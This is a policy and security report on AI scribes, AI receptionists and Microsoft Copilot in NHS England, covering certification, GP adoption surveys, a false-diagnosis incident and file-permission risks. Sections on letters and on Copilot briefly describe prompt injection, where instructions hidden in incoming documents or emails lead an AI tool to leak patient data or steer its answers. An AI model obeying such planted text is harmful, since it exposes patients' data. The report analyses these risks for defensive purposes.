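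NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* tells buyers that "all assurance and decision-making sits with your local NHS organisation". This is easy to miss, and The Medical Republic's *NHS gives the go ahead to 19 AI scribes* described the listed products as approved. NHS England's guidance invites the same misunderstanding by calling the registry "an accepted list of suppliers", though it also tells buyers to establish independently whether a scribe is a medical device rather than rely on suppliers' declarations.

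The registry saves a short-staffed buyer some work. Essex LMC had drafted a letter with ten questions for practices to send to each supplier, such as how long it keeps recordings and whether it uses patient data to train its AI. A buyer can now get much of the standard evidence from the hub. That should include the maker's clinical safety documents. Hospital staff told HSSIB that some suppliers had withheld these until a trust signed a contract.

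The buyer still has to complete the DCB0160 assessment and the DPIA, set up access to the record system, train staff and check the scribe's output. NHS England has published a template DPIA, but a practice without a safety officer would probably gain more from an example hazard log or safety case. NHS England had planned to publish these in early 2026. By May, its *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* gave the publication date only as 2026 or 2027.

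Buyers are also supposed to collect and analyse data on a scribe's performance independently of the manufacturer. Many trusts in the chest-scan programme had no analyst who could do this. The registry saves time mostly before the purchase, because this monitoring continues for as long as staff use the scribe.

NHS England advises organisations that lack the skills for the safety or data protection work to ask their integrated care board (ICB) for help. But SSLMCs, which represents GPs in Surrey and Sussex, warned that many ICBs could not yet provide this help consistently. Micklewright says ICBs have since been told to give up their digital work altogether. A practice that cannot get help is still responsible for compliance.

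A scribe that connects directly to a GP record system goes through IM1, a more thorough national process. NHS England and the record system's supplier review the product's technical design, clinical safety and data handling. For AI products, they look at the documents for the whole product. This process had its own delays, and Essex LMC reported that they made access to apparently compliant scribes uneven between the two main GP record systems. A doctor can avoid the wait by using a separate scribe and pasting its text into the record, but that scribe will not have had the IM1 review.

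### Whether shortage explains the non-compliance

Paperwork gives doctors an obvious reason to want scribes. Anil Mehta, a GP in east London who uses a compliant one, told Sky News that it takes up 30% of his week. Practices also have few people who can assess the products. SSLMCs thought it unrealistic for every practice to appoint its own clinical safety officer, noting that the practitioner-level course costs £475 and has few places. It suggested that ICBs pay for a GP to do the work for many practices.

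David Wrigley, deputy chair of the BMA's GP committee, told Sky News that GPs "haven't got the technical knowledge" to examine the products and that NHS England should help them. The union has an interest in moving this responsibility away from its members. But a practice with a few doctors and a manager probably couldn't judge a penetration test report.

The workload explains why doctors wanted scribes, and the lack of reviewers explains why a practice that knew the rules might not have followed them, but neither explains the behaviour of a doctor who did not know that a scribe needed a review. One GP surveyed in *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) compared a scribe to a Dictaphone and saw no reason to ask patients for consent. A GP who sees a scribe that way is unlikely to commission a safety assessment, however many colleagues are available to do one. The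 2026 preprint *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* describes a lack of support for clinicians who want to verify a scribe's regulatory status or its supplier's promises about data.

NHS England was still working out some of the rules after its warning letter, and it published detailed guidance on patient information only in spring 2026, almost a year later. Digital Health News' *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that clinicians do not need explicit consent to use a scribe for a patient's own care, but they must tell patients at the start of the appointment and respect any objection. Organisations should normally delete the recording and transcript once a clinician has checked the summary.

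NHS England's companion advice for clinicians, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, tells them to check that their organisation has approved the product. If the organisation has no policy on scribes, they should speak to the relevant people, who may include its IT, clinical safety or information governance team, though a small practice may have none of these.

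National promotion is another explanation, and it applies to well-staffed organisations too. NHS England was promoting the benefits of scribes before it had a list of suppliers, and Derksen and colleagues write that only a handful of suppliers had taken the initiative to meet its standards. In the summer of 2025, a practice that wanted to adopt a scribe and follow the rules had few products to choose from. The pressure to adopt has grown since then. In its current planning framework, NHS England directs organisations to deploy scribes "at pace".

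No published study compares better- and worse-staffed organisations on whether their scribes met the standards. The closest evidence comes from Blease and colleagues, who report scribe use by practice size. Six of the 111 GPs in the smallest practices (5%) used a scribe, compared with 64 of the 367 in the largest (17%). These figures measure adoption, not compliance, and a small practice is not necessarily short of staff for its number of patients. But they don't support the idea that the practices with the fewest resources adopted scribes fastest.

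Staff shortages therefore explain the demand for scribes better than they explain the missing checks. They probably contributed to the missing checks too, but free trials, unclear rules and official enthusiasm could have produced much the same result in a well-staffed practice. More evidence may come from HSSIB, which has opened an investigation into scribes, according to Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026). A team that includes researchers from Cambridge, University College London and the Nuffield Trust is also starting a second phase of evaluation. Morris, Shand and colleagues published the protocol in October in *Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technology in the National Health Service in England* (2026).

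### Which scribes are medical devices

On 29 July 2026 the MHRA settled when an AI scribe counts as a medical device, a question that had confused buyers for more than a year. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. The regulator gives nine examples, most of which appear in the table below. The last column adds what each kind of product would need to access.

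| What the product does | Medical device? | What it needs to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to check | No | The conversation |
| Suggests clinical codes for conditions that somebody named aloud | No | The conversation and a list of codes |
| Drafts a letter or discharge summary for a clinician to edit, using the patient's record | No | The conversation and the record |
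| Suggests diagnoses or treatments | Yes | The conversation and, in some products, test results in the record |
| Saves notes and orders tests without a clinician's review | Yes | The record, with permission to change it, and the ordering system |

An AI scribe that only summarises consultations still counts as a medical device if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A disclaimer does not exempt the product if the maker promotes a diagnostic feature elsewhere.

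This guidance is more lenient than the 2025 letter, in which NHS England required class 1 registration for any scribe that summarised consultations. The MHRA would not now fault a product whose only failing in June 2025 was that it lacked this registration. Some of the non-compliance in the letter may therefore have mattered little, though nobody has published a breakdown showing how much.

The Royal College of Physicians objected in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* that the guidance departs from the registry's original requirement. Other critics, cited in BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, argue that the guidance leaves doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess.

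The change removes less outside scrutiny than it might seem, because suppliers certify class 1 devices themselves. Independent certification is required only from class 2a upwards, and a device that provides decisive information for a diagnosis belongs in class 2a. But the maker of any medical device has a legal duty to monitor its safety after sale. A scribe that is not a device carries no such duty, so the hospital's own monitoring becomes more important. The DCB0129 and DCB0160 safety standards still apply to both kinds of product.

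Buyers could still be confused. NHS England published version 3 of its guidance on the same day, partly to align it with the MHRA, but a box in the appendix still says that using generative AI to summarise a consultation would probably make a scribe a medical device.

### When a scribe can change the record

The MHRA classifies a product as a medical device based on its medical purpose, not on how much access it has. A scribe that suggests a diagnosis from the conversation alone is a device, but one that reads a patient's whole record to draft a letter is not. Hospitals therefore cannot use device status to decide how much security scrutiny a scribe needs.

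If a doctor copies a scribe's text into the record by hand, the main security questions for the practice are where the recording goes, who can open it, when the supplier deletes it and whether the supplier uses it for anything else. An attacker who broke into the scribe could steal conversations but could not use the scribe to change the record, because it isn't connected to the record system.

NHS England describes integrating AI scribes with the patient record as essential, because manual copying can introduce mistakes or put notes in the wrong patient's file. This is a good clinical safety argument, but integration also gives the scribe access to the record system. The hospital has to decide which records the scribe can open, whether it can alter existing entries and whether the logs will distinguish its work from the doctor's.

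For scribes that are not connected, NHS England suggests that clinicians add a note to the entry saying they used AI. The note helps later readers, but a busy doctor has to remember to add it. A connected scribe should record its own actions automatically.

The reviewer has to check the clinical codes as well as the text of the notes, because other software can act on the codes. A practice may use them to find patients with diabetes or to decide whom to call in for a check, so a wrong code can put a patient on the wrong list without anybody reading the notes. The hospital also needs a way to find and correct every code that a faulty version of the AI scribe added.

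Letters take patient data outside the organisation. If the scribe only drafts a letter, the doctor can still notice a wrong address or a paragraph about somebody else. If the scribe can also send letters, the hospital needs to restrict who can receive them and require approval before each one goes out.

A scribe with access to the patient record may also read text written by outsiders. NHS England warns buyers that attackers can use prompt injection to extract personal data. A scribe that uses old correspondence to draft a new letter might read an attacker's instructions in a document that somebody sent to the hospital. If the scribe could only draft, a clinician would see the result first, but a scribe with permission to send could disclose the data before anyone had looked.

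The MHRA describes the scribe in its example, which saves notes and orders tests by itself, as an AI agent. Ordinary scribes stay outside device regulation partly because a clinician reviews their output. If a tired doctor approves every draft without reading it, the scribe is in practice writing to the record unsupervised, although its legal status has not changed. NHS England and the MHRA ask boards to consider this tendency to trust automated output too readily in their joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026).

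According to the same letter, scribes are likely to start creating discharge summaries and ordering medicines or diagnostic tests. NHS England advises organisations to buy products that can connect to the patient record, partly to support more advanced functions like these. A trust that chooses a note-taking tool today may therefore also be choosing its first agent, and could receive the new functions as an update to software it has already approved.

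NHS England and the MHRA tell boards to review any change that might alter a product's regulatory status, and advise them to secure contractual rights to audit the supplier and manage changes, including updates to the AI model. A trust with a procurement team can negotiate such rights, but a GP who signed up for a free trial has probably accepted the supplier's terms.

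## General practice: who uses AI and who checks it

A GP practice in England is usually a small business that some of its doctors own and run under a contract with the NHS. It is the data controller for its patients' records, so it is legally responsible for how its staff and suppliers use them. Few practices have security staff. The practice manager often handles new software, along with rotas, pay and complaints.

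NHS England's *Guide for Software Risk Management in GP Practices* (2025) explains that a practice can buy its own software but must tell its integrated care board about any software the board did not supply. The practice remains responsible for data protection and clinical safety.

Practices also depend on a few record-system suppliers. Of the 598 GPs whom Derksen and colleagues surveyed, 92% used EMIS Web or SystmOne, so an AI tool that reads or changes records has to work with one of them. Some AI tools arrive through software a practice already has. NHS England's *AI in General Practice* (2025), a report on the South East, links the lead of Accurx's scribe in the region to the company's strategy of enabling the scribe in all Accurx desktop installations that run with EMIS. A few GPs told Derksen and colleagues they had started using a scribe because it popped up on their toolbar.

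Most of the evidence from general practice is about chatbots and scribes. Less of it covers the tools that answer telephones, sort requests and file letters, which are closer to agents. Very little of the evidence measures security review.

### How many GPs use AI

The largest survey is Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?*, produced with the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), the GPs' professional body. The college added questions about AI to its 2025 member survey, and 2,108 practising GPs answered them.

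A team led by Charlotte Blease, a health researcher at Uppsala University, has surveyed about 1,000 GPs a year through Doctors.net.uk, an online network for doctors. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) reports the January 2025 results and compares them with those for 2024. The January 2026 results come from *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession* (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026). The table also includes two surveys that asked only about AI scribes.

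| Survey | Date | GPs | What they used | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blease and colleagues | February 2024 | 1,006 | Generative AI | 20% |
| Blease and colleagues | January 2025 | 1,005 | Generative AI | 25% |
| Nuffield Trust and RCGP | Summer 2025 | 2,108 | Any AI tool | 28% |
| Blease and colleagues | August 2025 | 1,003 | An AI scribe | 14% |
| Derksen and colleagues | September to October 2025 | 598 | An AI scribe | 40% |
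| Blease and colleagues | January 2026 | 1,004 | Generative AI | 52% |

The two figures for scribes are only weeks apart and cannot both be right for GPs in general. Derksen and colleagues recruited through a market research company, and their sample had too many younger doctors and men. Adjusting for sex and job role raised their estimate to 43%, so differences in sex and job role do not explain the gap. All the surveys relied on volunteers, who may be more interested in technology than other GPs.

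The trend is more reliable than any single figure because Blease's team asked the same main question on the same website each year. The share of GPs using generative AI doubled between 2025 and 2026. Scribes account for part of the rise, but the number of GPs who used ChatGPT also doubled, from 176 to 351.

GPs mostly use AI for paperwork. In January 2026, 51% of GPs who used AI wrote letters with it and 41% produced notes during consultations. But 28% used it to suggest diagnoses and 27% to look at treatment options. Locums, who cover shifts at different practices, were more than twice as likely as GP partners to use it for diagnosis (47% against 21%). A locum may work at a practice for only a few days, so the practice manager has little chance to find out which tools they bring.

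### Chatbots, training and employers

In the Nuffield Trust survey, more than half of the GPs who used AI had at least one tool that their practice had not provided. Of all GPs surveyed, 13% used only AI provided by their practice, 11% used only tools they had obtained themselves, and 4% used both.

In Blease and colleagues' January 2026 survey, ChatGPT was the most common tool. Two-thirds of the GPs who used AI named it, or 35% of all respondents. A GP can ask a chatbot about a drug without disclosing anything about a patient, but a referral letter needs clinical details. The published figures do not show how many GPs entered identifying information, or whether they used personal accounts or ones their employer had checked.

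In January 2025, 95% of GPs surveyed by Blease and colleagues said their employer had given them no training in generative AI, and 85% said their employer had not encouraged them to use it. Only 3% (35 GPs) said their employer had prohibited it. These GPs were more likely to use AI than those without a ban, perhaps because employers banned it after finding out that staff were using it. The group is small, but it provides no evidence that a ban alone stops unapproved use. The 2026 results include no newer figures on training or bans.

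The Nuffield Trust's focus groups suggested that some integrated care boards (ICBs) forbid all AI while others encourage practices to try it. RCGP's *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* (2025) describes doctors choosing tools based on colleagues' experience or direct marketing. Becks Fisher, a GP and the Nuffield Trust's research director, called the result a "wild west".

A staff shortage can explain why a particular practice has no time to write a policy or train its doctors. It is a weaker explanation for why 95% of GPs have had no training, because many of them must work in well-staffed practices. NHS England's detailed guidance also covered scribes rather than the general chatbots that more GPs were using.

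### Whether shortage drives adoption

The Nuffield Trust found that 27% of GPs who said they worked in more deprived areas used AI, compared with 35% in more affluent areas. If shortage were the main cause of adoption, GPs in poorer areas might be expected to use more AI. The finding therefore counts against the claim that institutions with the fewest resources adopt AI fastest.

Derksen and colleagues found no clear link between scribe use and most measures of the local population, including education and economic activity. But they used averages for whole local authorities, which can contain both rich and poor neighbourhoods. The Nuffield Trust asked GPs to describe their own area, which is more local but depends on the doctor's judgement. Neither survey measured vacancies, and a practice in a poor area may be fully staffed.

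Differences by practice size are consistent with the Nuffield Trust's result. In January 2026, 32% of GPs in practices with up to 5,000 patients used generative AI, compared with 58% in practices with more than 12,500. The smallest practices also used scribes least in August 2025. Blease and colleagues suggest that larger organisations have the infrastructure to make such tools part of routine work. They could not adjust for age or role, so differences in who works in large practices may explain some of the gap.

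GPs with moderate workloads were the most likely to have used a scribe, although the busiest GPs have more consultations to write up and so more to gain from one. Derksen and colleagues asked GPs how many clinical sessions, of about four hours each, they worked in a week. Of those who worked up to four sessions, 45% had used a scribe at some point, compared with 70% of those who worked five or six and 64% of those who worked seven or more. GPs who regularly did private work were also more likely to have used a scribe than those who did none (78% against 55%).

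The GMC, which regulates doctors, reports in *AI and smarter systems help doctors reclaim time for patients* that 60% of GPs find it difficult at least once a week to give the care they would like. Doctors named inadequate staffing among the barriers. These pressures can create demand for AI almost everywhere, but whether a practice can provide it depends on money, IT support and a manager with time.

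The difference between rich and poor areas was clearest for AI that practices provided. Among GPs who used AI, those in deprived areas were less likely to have a tool from their practice, so more of them may have relied on tools they found themselves. Poorer areas could therefore have less AI overall but a larger share that nobody at the practice has examined. This is an inference, because the surveys did not cover who had checked each tool.

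### Telephones, triage and letters

NHS England commissioned Redmoor Health, a digital health company, to ask suppliers which AI and automation tools practices in the South East were using in mid-2025. The NHS England report lists 54 products from 46 suppliers and has information on about 60% of them. Suppliers provided the numbers, some did not reply, and a practice can appear in several categories.

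| Task | Practices reported | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Registering new patients | 358 | Copies details from a form into the record system |
| Filing and coding letters | 197 | Reads incoming letters and suggests or adds clinical codes |
| Triage and routing | 136 | Sorts patients' requests and sends them to a member of staff or service |
| Inviting patients for checks | 121 | Finds patients who are due and sends the invitations |
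| Processing normal test results | 75 | Files results according to the practice's rules |
| Processing prescriptions | 75 | Handles repeat or low-risk requests |

Much of this software follows fixed rules, so it is automation rather than an AI agent. The AI letter tools are not agents either if a person approves every entry. The automated telephone receptionists that 17 practices used, which the report counts under triage, come closest to being agents.

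Wavenet, which sells an AI receptionist made by InTouchNow, says the software answers calls at once, asks the practice's usual questions, and either submits an online request or transfers the caller to a member of staff. InTouchNow's founder, Daniel Park, told European Business Magazine that its voice agent can also book, change and cancel appointments. Both descriptions come from companies selling the product. The software needs little access to pass on a request, but it needs permission to write to the appointment system to change bookings.

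Because of that permission, the practice has to decide how the software confirms who is calling, and whether somebody who knows a patient's name and date of birth could cancel that patient's appointment. A certificate for the supplier's own IT doesn't cover these questions. A human receptionist might notice the same voice cancelling 20 appointments. Park says his product can handle hundreds of callers at once, so it needs another way to detect this.

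Some suppliers sent Redmoor complete safety and security documents, but others wrote only that they complied with all requirements. Anima's triage tool was in 93 practices, more than any other in the region, and the company gave a general assurance for it without naming a standard. For the letter tool on the same platform, it confirmed DTAC, DCB0129, Cyber Essentials and registration as a class I medical device. The missing detail for the triage tool may therefore reflect how somebody filled in the form. InTouchNow confirmed DTAC and DCB0129 but said that its class I registration was still in progress. According to NHS England's report, triage tools are likely to need the stricter class IIa registration.

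Suppliers of automation for letters, prescriptions and test results did not consistently provide evidence of DCB0129 compliance, although their products change patient records directly. NHS England found that practices or small groups of practices had bought their AI tools independently, and that ICBs had commissioned none of the tools in the report. Commissioning may differ elsewhere, because 13% of current scribe users in Derksen and colleagues' UK survey said an ICB or health board had commissioned their scribe.

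In February 2026, NHS England's *Virtual (AI) Receptionist Solutions* warned practices that an AI receptionist could put them in breach of their NHS contract. Practices must buy telephone systems from an approved framework when their current contracts end, and must supply call data nationally. Most AI receptionist companies are not on that framework. If the software takes calls before they reach the approved telephone system, the practice may lose track of how many it receives.

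NHS England also advises practices to agree in advance which supplier will fix a fault, to seek assurances such as 99.9% availability during surgery hours, and to keep other routes open for patients who struggle with automated systems. It discourages practices from transferring their telephone number to an outside supplier, because they could find it hard to restore their telephone service if the two companies have a dispute.

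On security, the advice names certificates for the supplier and rules for handling recordings and other patient data, but does not mention which systems the receptionist can reach, what it may change or who reads its logs. It also tells practices to make sure the product meets DCB0129 but omits DCB0160, the standard for the organisation that deploys it. A manager could therefore follow the advice and collect the supplier's safety documents without writing the practice's own. A GP pointed out the omission of DCB0160 in a comment on Pulse's *GPs told to ensure they are not breaching contract*, which reported that an ICB in the north of England had sent the same advice to its practices.

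### A false diagnosis of diabetes in London

The best-documented failure involved Annie, a letter tool made by Anima. In 2025 a healthy man in his mid-twenties was invited to a diabetic eye screening, although no doctor had diagnosed him with diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, traced the invitation to a summary in the man's GP record labelled "generated by Annie AI".

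The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis at about the time the entry appeared. The summary omitted this and described chest pain and breathlessness, probable angina caused by heart disease, and type 2 diabetes, with a list of drugs and doses. It gave the hospital's name and address as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, "Health City".

Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, told Nolan that a member of staff reviews every document before the practice files it. In this case, the reviewer noticed the mistake in the summary and began to correct it, but was distracted and accidentally saved the original version.

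No later check caught the false diagnosis before the invitation went out, presumably because the screening service relied on the record. The patient read the invitation and decided it was an administrative mistake. He happened to have a blood test the next day, and the nurse questioned the diagnosis and opened his notes with him. They found the summary there. Without that appointment, the false diagnosis might have stayed in his record longer, and another doctor could have relied on it.

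Noble called it "a one-off case of human error". Another NHS employee told Nolan that such errors are "fairly inevitable" if an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. Both may be partly right. The reviewer made the final mistake, but the software had produced a dangerous draft and let somebody save it unchanged. A simple automatic check of the hospital's name against a list of real hospitals would probably have caught this error. Anima did not answer Nolan's questions.

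Reviewers of AI text regularly have to catch mistakes. In August 2025, 32% of the 141 scribe users in Blease and colleagues' survey said they found errors often or always. Most called the errors minor or moderate, but 14% of users described them as significant to critical. A practice that processes hundreds of letters a week therefore needs reviewers who can work without interruption, which is difficult when they also cover the front desk. Nolan does not report how many staff the London practice had, so it is unclear whether a shortage caused the distraction.

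This was a clinical safety failure, not an attack. But an attacker who hid instructions in a letter would rely on the same weakness, because the resulting false text would reach the record if the reviewer missed it or saved the wrong version. An agent that filed letters without approval would remove the reviewer, who was the one person to notice the error in London.

### What a practice should ask a supplier

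The letter that Essex LMC drafted for practices to send to suppliers of AI scribes contains ten questions. In shortened form, they are:

1. How long do you keep recordings and transcripts, and where?
2. How can you delete them promptly if the practice asks?
3. How well can you detect, resist and recover from an attack, and what improvements do you plan?
4. Do you remove or disguise patients' identities, and at what stage?
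5. Do you use patient data for your own purposes, such as training AI, and on what legal basis?
6. Does the product have IM1 or another relevant NHS approval?
7. Can you send authenticated documents that explicitly cover this product?
8. Do those documents cover every function, including summaries, coding and links to record systems?
9. How do you keep track of the compliance promises you make to customers?
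10. Will you provide up-to-date data protection and safety documents, and maintain them as the product changes?

A practice manager can judge some of the answers without technical training. If a supplier says it keeps recordings for a year, the manager can ask why. The eighth question is particularly useful, because a supplier may have evidence for transcription but none for a coding function it added later. The answer to the third question is much harder to judge, because the evidence may be a penetration test report.

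The letter was written for AI scribes, so a practice that wants an agent also needs to find out which actions the software can take without approval, whether it has its own login, what its logs record and how staff can stop it. If the tool reads incoming letters, the practice should also ask how the supplier tests it against hidden instructions. Essex LMC warns that completing a DPIA will not by itself demonstrate compliance.

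### The time it takes to check one tool

The hours below are assumptions, not measurements, for a case where the supplier cooperates, the practice has a DPIA template, and a clinician with safety training is available.

| Task | Assumed hours |
|---|---|
| Send the questions, chase the supplier and read its documents | 6 |
| Write the DPIA | 8 |
| Complete the DCB0160 plan, hazard log, safety case and summary | 16 |
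| Set up access, train staff and tell patients | 8 |
| **Total before use** | **38** |
| Check samples, incidents and updates | 2 a month |

On these figures, one tool takes about a working week of staff time before launch and three days a year afterwards. A practice that adopted a scribe, a letter tool, a triage system and an AI telephone receptionist would need about four weeks of staff time before all four were in use. Even if the true figure is half that, a manager in a small practice would struggle to find the time, and a clinician would have to do part of the work.

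If each of the 197 South East practices with letter tools spent 38 hours on its own review, they would spend about 7,500 hours in total, or more than four years of one full-time person's work. Most of that time would go into reviewing a handful of products. NHS SCW, which provides IT services to practices in the region, calls the DCB0160 process "siloed and repetitive". It has developed a shared assessment for practices that use the same tool for a similar purpose, and says this could work for anything from two practices to the whole country.

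Nobody knows how many practices do these checks. The studies that found safety documents missing for most NHS tools covered trusts and ICBs but not general practice. Redmoor's survey covered suppliers' compliance but not whether practices had completed their own assessments. According to the BMA GP committee's summary of NHS England's 2025 scribe guidance, Care Quality Commission inspectors will consider whether a practice has a DPIA, trained staff and a way to report incidents. Records from those inspections could give a first estimate, but those three items would show little about what an agent can access or who monitors it.

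## AI agents in NHS hospitals: the national Copilot contract and Great Ormond Street

GP practices have mostly chosen their own AI tools, but hospitals are getting AI agents by two different routes. On 7 June 2026 NHS England announced that it would give 505,000 staff Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that works inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. The contract also lets trusts build agents. In November, Great Ormond Street Hospital, a specialist children's hospital in London, announced a 15-month programme to work out how agents can operate safely in a hospital.

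Copilot on its own is an assistant. It drafts, searches and summarises, and a person decides what to do with the result. The public documents about it deal mainly with time savings and data protection, so they are only partial evidence about security scrutiny. The Great Ormond Street programme involves agents, but it is at an early stage, and the evidence so far covers the hospital's planned checks but not their results.

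### Where the 43 minutes came from

The case for the purchase rests on a trial with more than 30,000 staff at 90 NHS organisations. According to NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools*, the trial found that Copilot could save an average of 43 minutes per person per day, or about two working days a month. The NHS support page *Introduction to Microsoft 365 Copilot* says the trial was meant to test whether Copilot improved people's work and to collect their feedback, so even a flawless trial would have revealed little about security.

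Digital Health's *Major NHS trial of AI-powered productivity tool delivers cost savings* (2025) reported that the results came from participants' own estimates; nobody timed the staff. Office Watch's *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”?*, which relies on Private Eye's account of a freedom of information release, traces the 43-minute figure to 86 case studies. The participating organisations nominated the case studies themselves, presumably choosing ones that had gone well. The same evaluation also gives savings of 33 minutes a day and of four hours a month, which is about 12 minutes per working day.

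Office Watch adds that the consultancy Accenture wrote the evaluation and sells Copilot installations. Accenture also processes data for the NHS email service on which Copilot runs. Office Watch's account is second-hand and openly hostile to Microsoft's marketing, but it is specific.

Other parts of government have published more about their methods. Government Digital Service's *M365 Copilot Experiment Findings Report* (2025) gives an average saving of 26 minutes a day, based partly on a user survey. The Department for Business and Trade's *Discover DBT’s M365 Copilot evaluation report* (2025) describes a diary study, supported by interviews and observed tasks, that found only small time savings on most tasks other than writing, searching and summarising. Office Watch reports that the tax office, HMRC, used a randomised design and found a saving of about an hour a week, or 12 minutes a day.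 Hospital work differs from tax work, but the true saving in hospitals is probably nearer 12 minutes a day than 43.

This affects security because the time saved is meant to relieve the shortage, but checking an AI tool also takes time. In *Beyond productivity*, Mahboob, Caruso and colleagues (2026) studied non-clinical AI and scribes in London's NHS through a literature review and discussions with staff and managers. They concluded that AI shifts work towards checking and oversight instead of simply reducing it. They also found that organisations were adopting AI faster than they were ready to, driven more by operational pressure than by strategy. These findings support the idea that shortages lead to hasty adoption, although they reflect perceptions in London and do not measure the checks at any one trust.

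### How far the rollout has got

More than 50,000 NHS staff were using Copilot by October 2025, according to Digital Health. NHS England expected the new contract to bring the total above 500,000 by October 2026. *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* (Constantin, 2026) values the contract at roughly £120 million. Each trust would receive licences in proportion to its headcount, typically about 2,000 at first.

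Microsoft (2026) announced a slower timetable, with 200,000 users in the first six months and a 12-month plan for onboarding everyone. If the six months began with the announcement, they end in December, two months after NHS England's target date for all 500,000. Perhaps NHS England was counting licences that trusts had received, while Microsoft was counting people who had started using them. Later in the summer, NHS England wrote that staff were "being given access". None of these statements gives the number of people using Copilot under the new contract.

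Central allocation also changed the order of the process. Previously, an organisation opted in, bought its own licences and had to meet certain conditions first. *Onboarding to M365 Copilot*, from the same support site, lists the licences a trust's users needed. The *M365 Copilot Technical Readiness Guide* also requires a second login step, with some exceptions, and says organisations should manage users' devices securely. A trust with no staff free to do this work could choose not to apply. The conditions may still apply, but NHS England did not mention them when it announced the allocation. A short-staffed trust now has licences on offer and a national deadline, which makes it harder to wait.

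### What NHS England checked and what it left to trusts

Copilot runs on NHS.net Connect, the shared email and office service formerly called NHSmail. In *Data Protection Impact Assessment*, Davenport (2025) assessed Copilot on that service for NHS England in July 2025, almost a year before the national deal. The assessment and the support site's pre-deal guidance together show how the work was split.

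| Area | Done nationally | Left to each organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | A DPIA for the assistant, which others can draw on | Its own DPIA and its own legal basis for using the data |
| Sensitive files | Labels that stop Copilot from reading a file | Getting staff to apply the labels |
| File access | Configuration of the shared service | Reviewing who can open what, and monitoring privacy settings |
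| Staff | An acceptable use policy and training material | Training people and making sure they know the policy |
| Agents | Guidance for local administrators | Its own DPIA and hazard log, and managing the agent-building tools |

The national assessment saves trusts some work, because 200 trusts do not each have to find out how Microsoft encrypts data or whether it trains its models on NHS documents. But the assessment was incomplete. Copilot can turn a user's request into a web search and send it to Microsoft's public Bing service. The search may contain personal data, and NHS England cannot control where Bing processes it. Davenport rated harm from this as more likely than not and marked the risk remaining after controls as "TBC", while the web search was switched on by default.

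An information governance lead and a senior member of the legal team reviewed the pilot version in October 2024. The list of reviewers has no entry for the July 2025 update, though the list may be out of date.

The more serious risk is that Copilot shows files to staff who should not see them. Davenport rated this risk medium before controls and low afterwards. But several of those controls are local, including monitoring privacy settings and managing permissions strictly. The low rating is only justified at a trust that has the staff to do this work, yet Davenport gives the same rating to every organisation on the service.

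### Old file permissions

Copilot can show users anything on the service that they already have permission to view, which makes forgotten files much easier to find. Suppose a manager saved a spreadsheet of staff sickness in a shared folder in 2021 and, to save time, let everybody in the trust open it. Nobody else came across it for five years. A colleague who asks Copilot why a department is short of staff could now receive an answer based on that spreadsheet.

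Many NHS organisations share a single installation of Microsoft 365, so the same mistake can reach beyond one trust. Davenport warns that every user of NHS.net Connect can open a file set to "public", and that Copilot could include it in an answer. A manager who chose that setting may have thought it shared the file only within one hospital.

National controls limit some of the damage. NHS England planned to set its "Official Sensitive" labels so that Copilot could not read files carrying them, but this protects only the files that someone has labelled. Automatic rules also scan shared files for NHS numbers, passport numbers and similar details. The rules restrict access when a user shares such a file outside the organisation but only send a warning when the user shares it internally, so they do little about files that too many colleagues can already open.

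Davenport's assessment includes a similar risk, that nobody reliably updates permissions when staff move or leave. In response, NHS England arranged for people to get a new account when they moved to an unrelated organisation. A clerk who moves from human resources to outpatients within one trust would keep the old account, so the trust has to remove the old permissions itself.

*Onboarding to Copilot Studio*, more guidance from the support site, encourages organisations to label their most sensitive sites first and have staff review who has access. Microsoft acknowledges in a guide to cleaning up such permissions that administrators may find it "overwhelming to know where to start".

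If each of a trust's 2,000 Copilot users spent an hour reviewing old files, they would recover that hour within a working week, even if Copilot saved them only 12 minutes a day. Old shared folders with no current owner are harder. If a trust had 300 of them and each took an administrator two hours, the job would take 600 hours, or about 16 weeks of one person's full-time work. These figures are assumptions, but the imbalance is likely to be real, because the trust cannot pool the few minutes Copilot saves each of thousands of people and give them to its IT department.

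### Instructions hidden in documents and emails

Copilot also reads emails and attachments from outsiders, so an attacker could use prompt injection to steer its answers. The user might see only the finished answer and not know that a document had influenced it. Loose file permissions make this worse, because Copilot can draw on everything its user can open.

Davenport mentions protection against prompt injection as one of Microsoft's controls, but prompt injection is not among the five risks rated in the assessment. A trust that relied on the assessment alone would be trusting Microsoft's claim without checking it, and the NCSC warns against depending on a model's built-in safeguards. Few trusts could test Microsoft's filters themselves, but they can reduce what an attacker would gain by closing off old folders and limiting what any agent may do.

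### Building agents under the contract

The new contract includes access to Copilot Studio, which staff can use to build agents, according to Microsoft. NHS England will be able to build agents and distribute them centrally, while trusts can make their own to help with tasks such as IT help desk requests, complaints and financial analysis. Microsoft uses the word "agent" broadly. An agent that only answers questions about the leave policy may take no action in any other system, which makes it closer to a chatbot.

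The national DPIA does not cover Copilot Studio. *Onboarding to Copilot Studio* tells organisations to use national material to prepare their own DPIA and hazard log, and each trust has to judge whether its security is good enough to turn the tool on. *How to Guide for Copilot Extensibility Management* tells local administrators how to manage Copilot Studio and three other ways of building agents. This guidance predates the contract, and NHS England may since have changed it. Under it, trusts had to do most of the checking for the part of Copilot that most needed security scrutiny.

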